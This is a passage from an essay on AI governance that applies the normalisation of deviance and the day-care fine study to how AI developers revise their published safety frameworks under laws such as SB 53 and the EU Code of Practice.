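A company can follow all its procedures sincerely and still become less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights. Because those flights had ended safely, NASA gradually accepted the damage as normal. The night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to stop it had to prove that it was unsafe, when the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to fly.

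*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers face the same danger. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, its managers may take this as evidence that their tests are good enough, and approve a more capable model on the same basis. Adding another required test would not solve the problem, because the drift is in how people interpret the results.

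Barkett and colleagues built their argument on three disasters, so it cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster. They also accept that companies may be revising their safety frameworks because they are learning from experience. They suggest checking what precedes each revision, which should be new information about safety if companies are learning, or moves by competitors if standards are drifting.

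Zhu's results show which way commitments moved but not what prompted each change, so they do not settle the question. The test would be hard to apply. Anthropic, for example, gave reasons of both kinds for version 3.0.

### Fines and the original motive

Writing a rule down can also change why people follow it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who came more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. Over the next few weeks, late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but parents kept coming late about as often.

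Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Or they may have worried about how the centre would react, until they learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Either explanation could apply to a developer under SB 53, because the law's capped fines put a price on breaking a framework.

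The comparison has limits, though. A parent could pay the day-care fine without embarrassment, but a company that broke its safety framework would face a public lawsuit and perhaps claims for damages. Parents also decided for themselves, while a chief executive who treats the fine as a price may have staff who disagree enough to resign or talk to journalists. The day-care study observed centres before the fine was introduced and compared them with centres that had no fine. Nobody has studied developers in this way, so there is no direct evidence that SB 53 has weakened anyone's motives. The largely voluntary pauses of 2026 are some evidence that it hasn't.

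In at least one case, a legal minimum replaced a stricter voluntary standard. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it wanted to match its regulatory obligations. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories to assess their frameworks at least once a year. Microsoft may still hold the discussion twice a year, though it is no longer committed to doing so.

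### The case for writing norms down anyway

Unwritten norms may weaken as often as written ones, so these findings don't show that norms weaken faster once they are written. Nobody can calculate a silent revision rate for unwritten norms. Anyone with both versions of Google DeepMind's framework can see that the company removed a number, but when OpenAI reportedly cut the time for safety tests in 2025, the public learned of it from unnamed sources and had no earlier text to compare with the new practice.

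Stelling and colleagues note that a company might improve its internal processes while simplifying what it publishes. Google DeepMind once named three internal councils that would review its decisions, and later wrote only of an "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still review those decisions. But the company could now stop consulting them without changing its framework, and outsiders would have no written commitment to cite against it.

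Better records would make it easier to tell when a company has weakened a promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they have done on each commitment six months after a joint pledge, and point to a web page where Anthropic already does something similar. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change in a revision and its direction. SB 53 requires only a justification, and the average silence of revisions has not fallen since the law took effect. On the strict reading, it was 60 per cent for the three earlier revisions and 67 per cent for the five later ones, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law by.

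A developer could easily list its changes, because it knows what it has edited. The list could still hide an important change among trivial ones, as a redline can by marking a deleted safeguard the same way as a corrected spelling. Regulators could also compare versions themselves. Signatories to the EU Code must send the AI Office each framework update within five business days, so the office already has the texts it needs.
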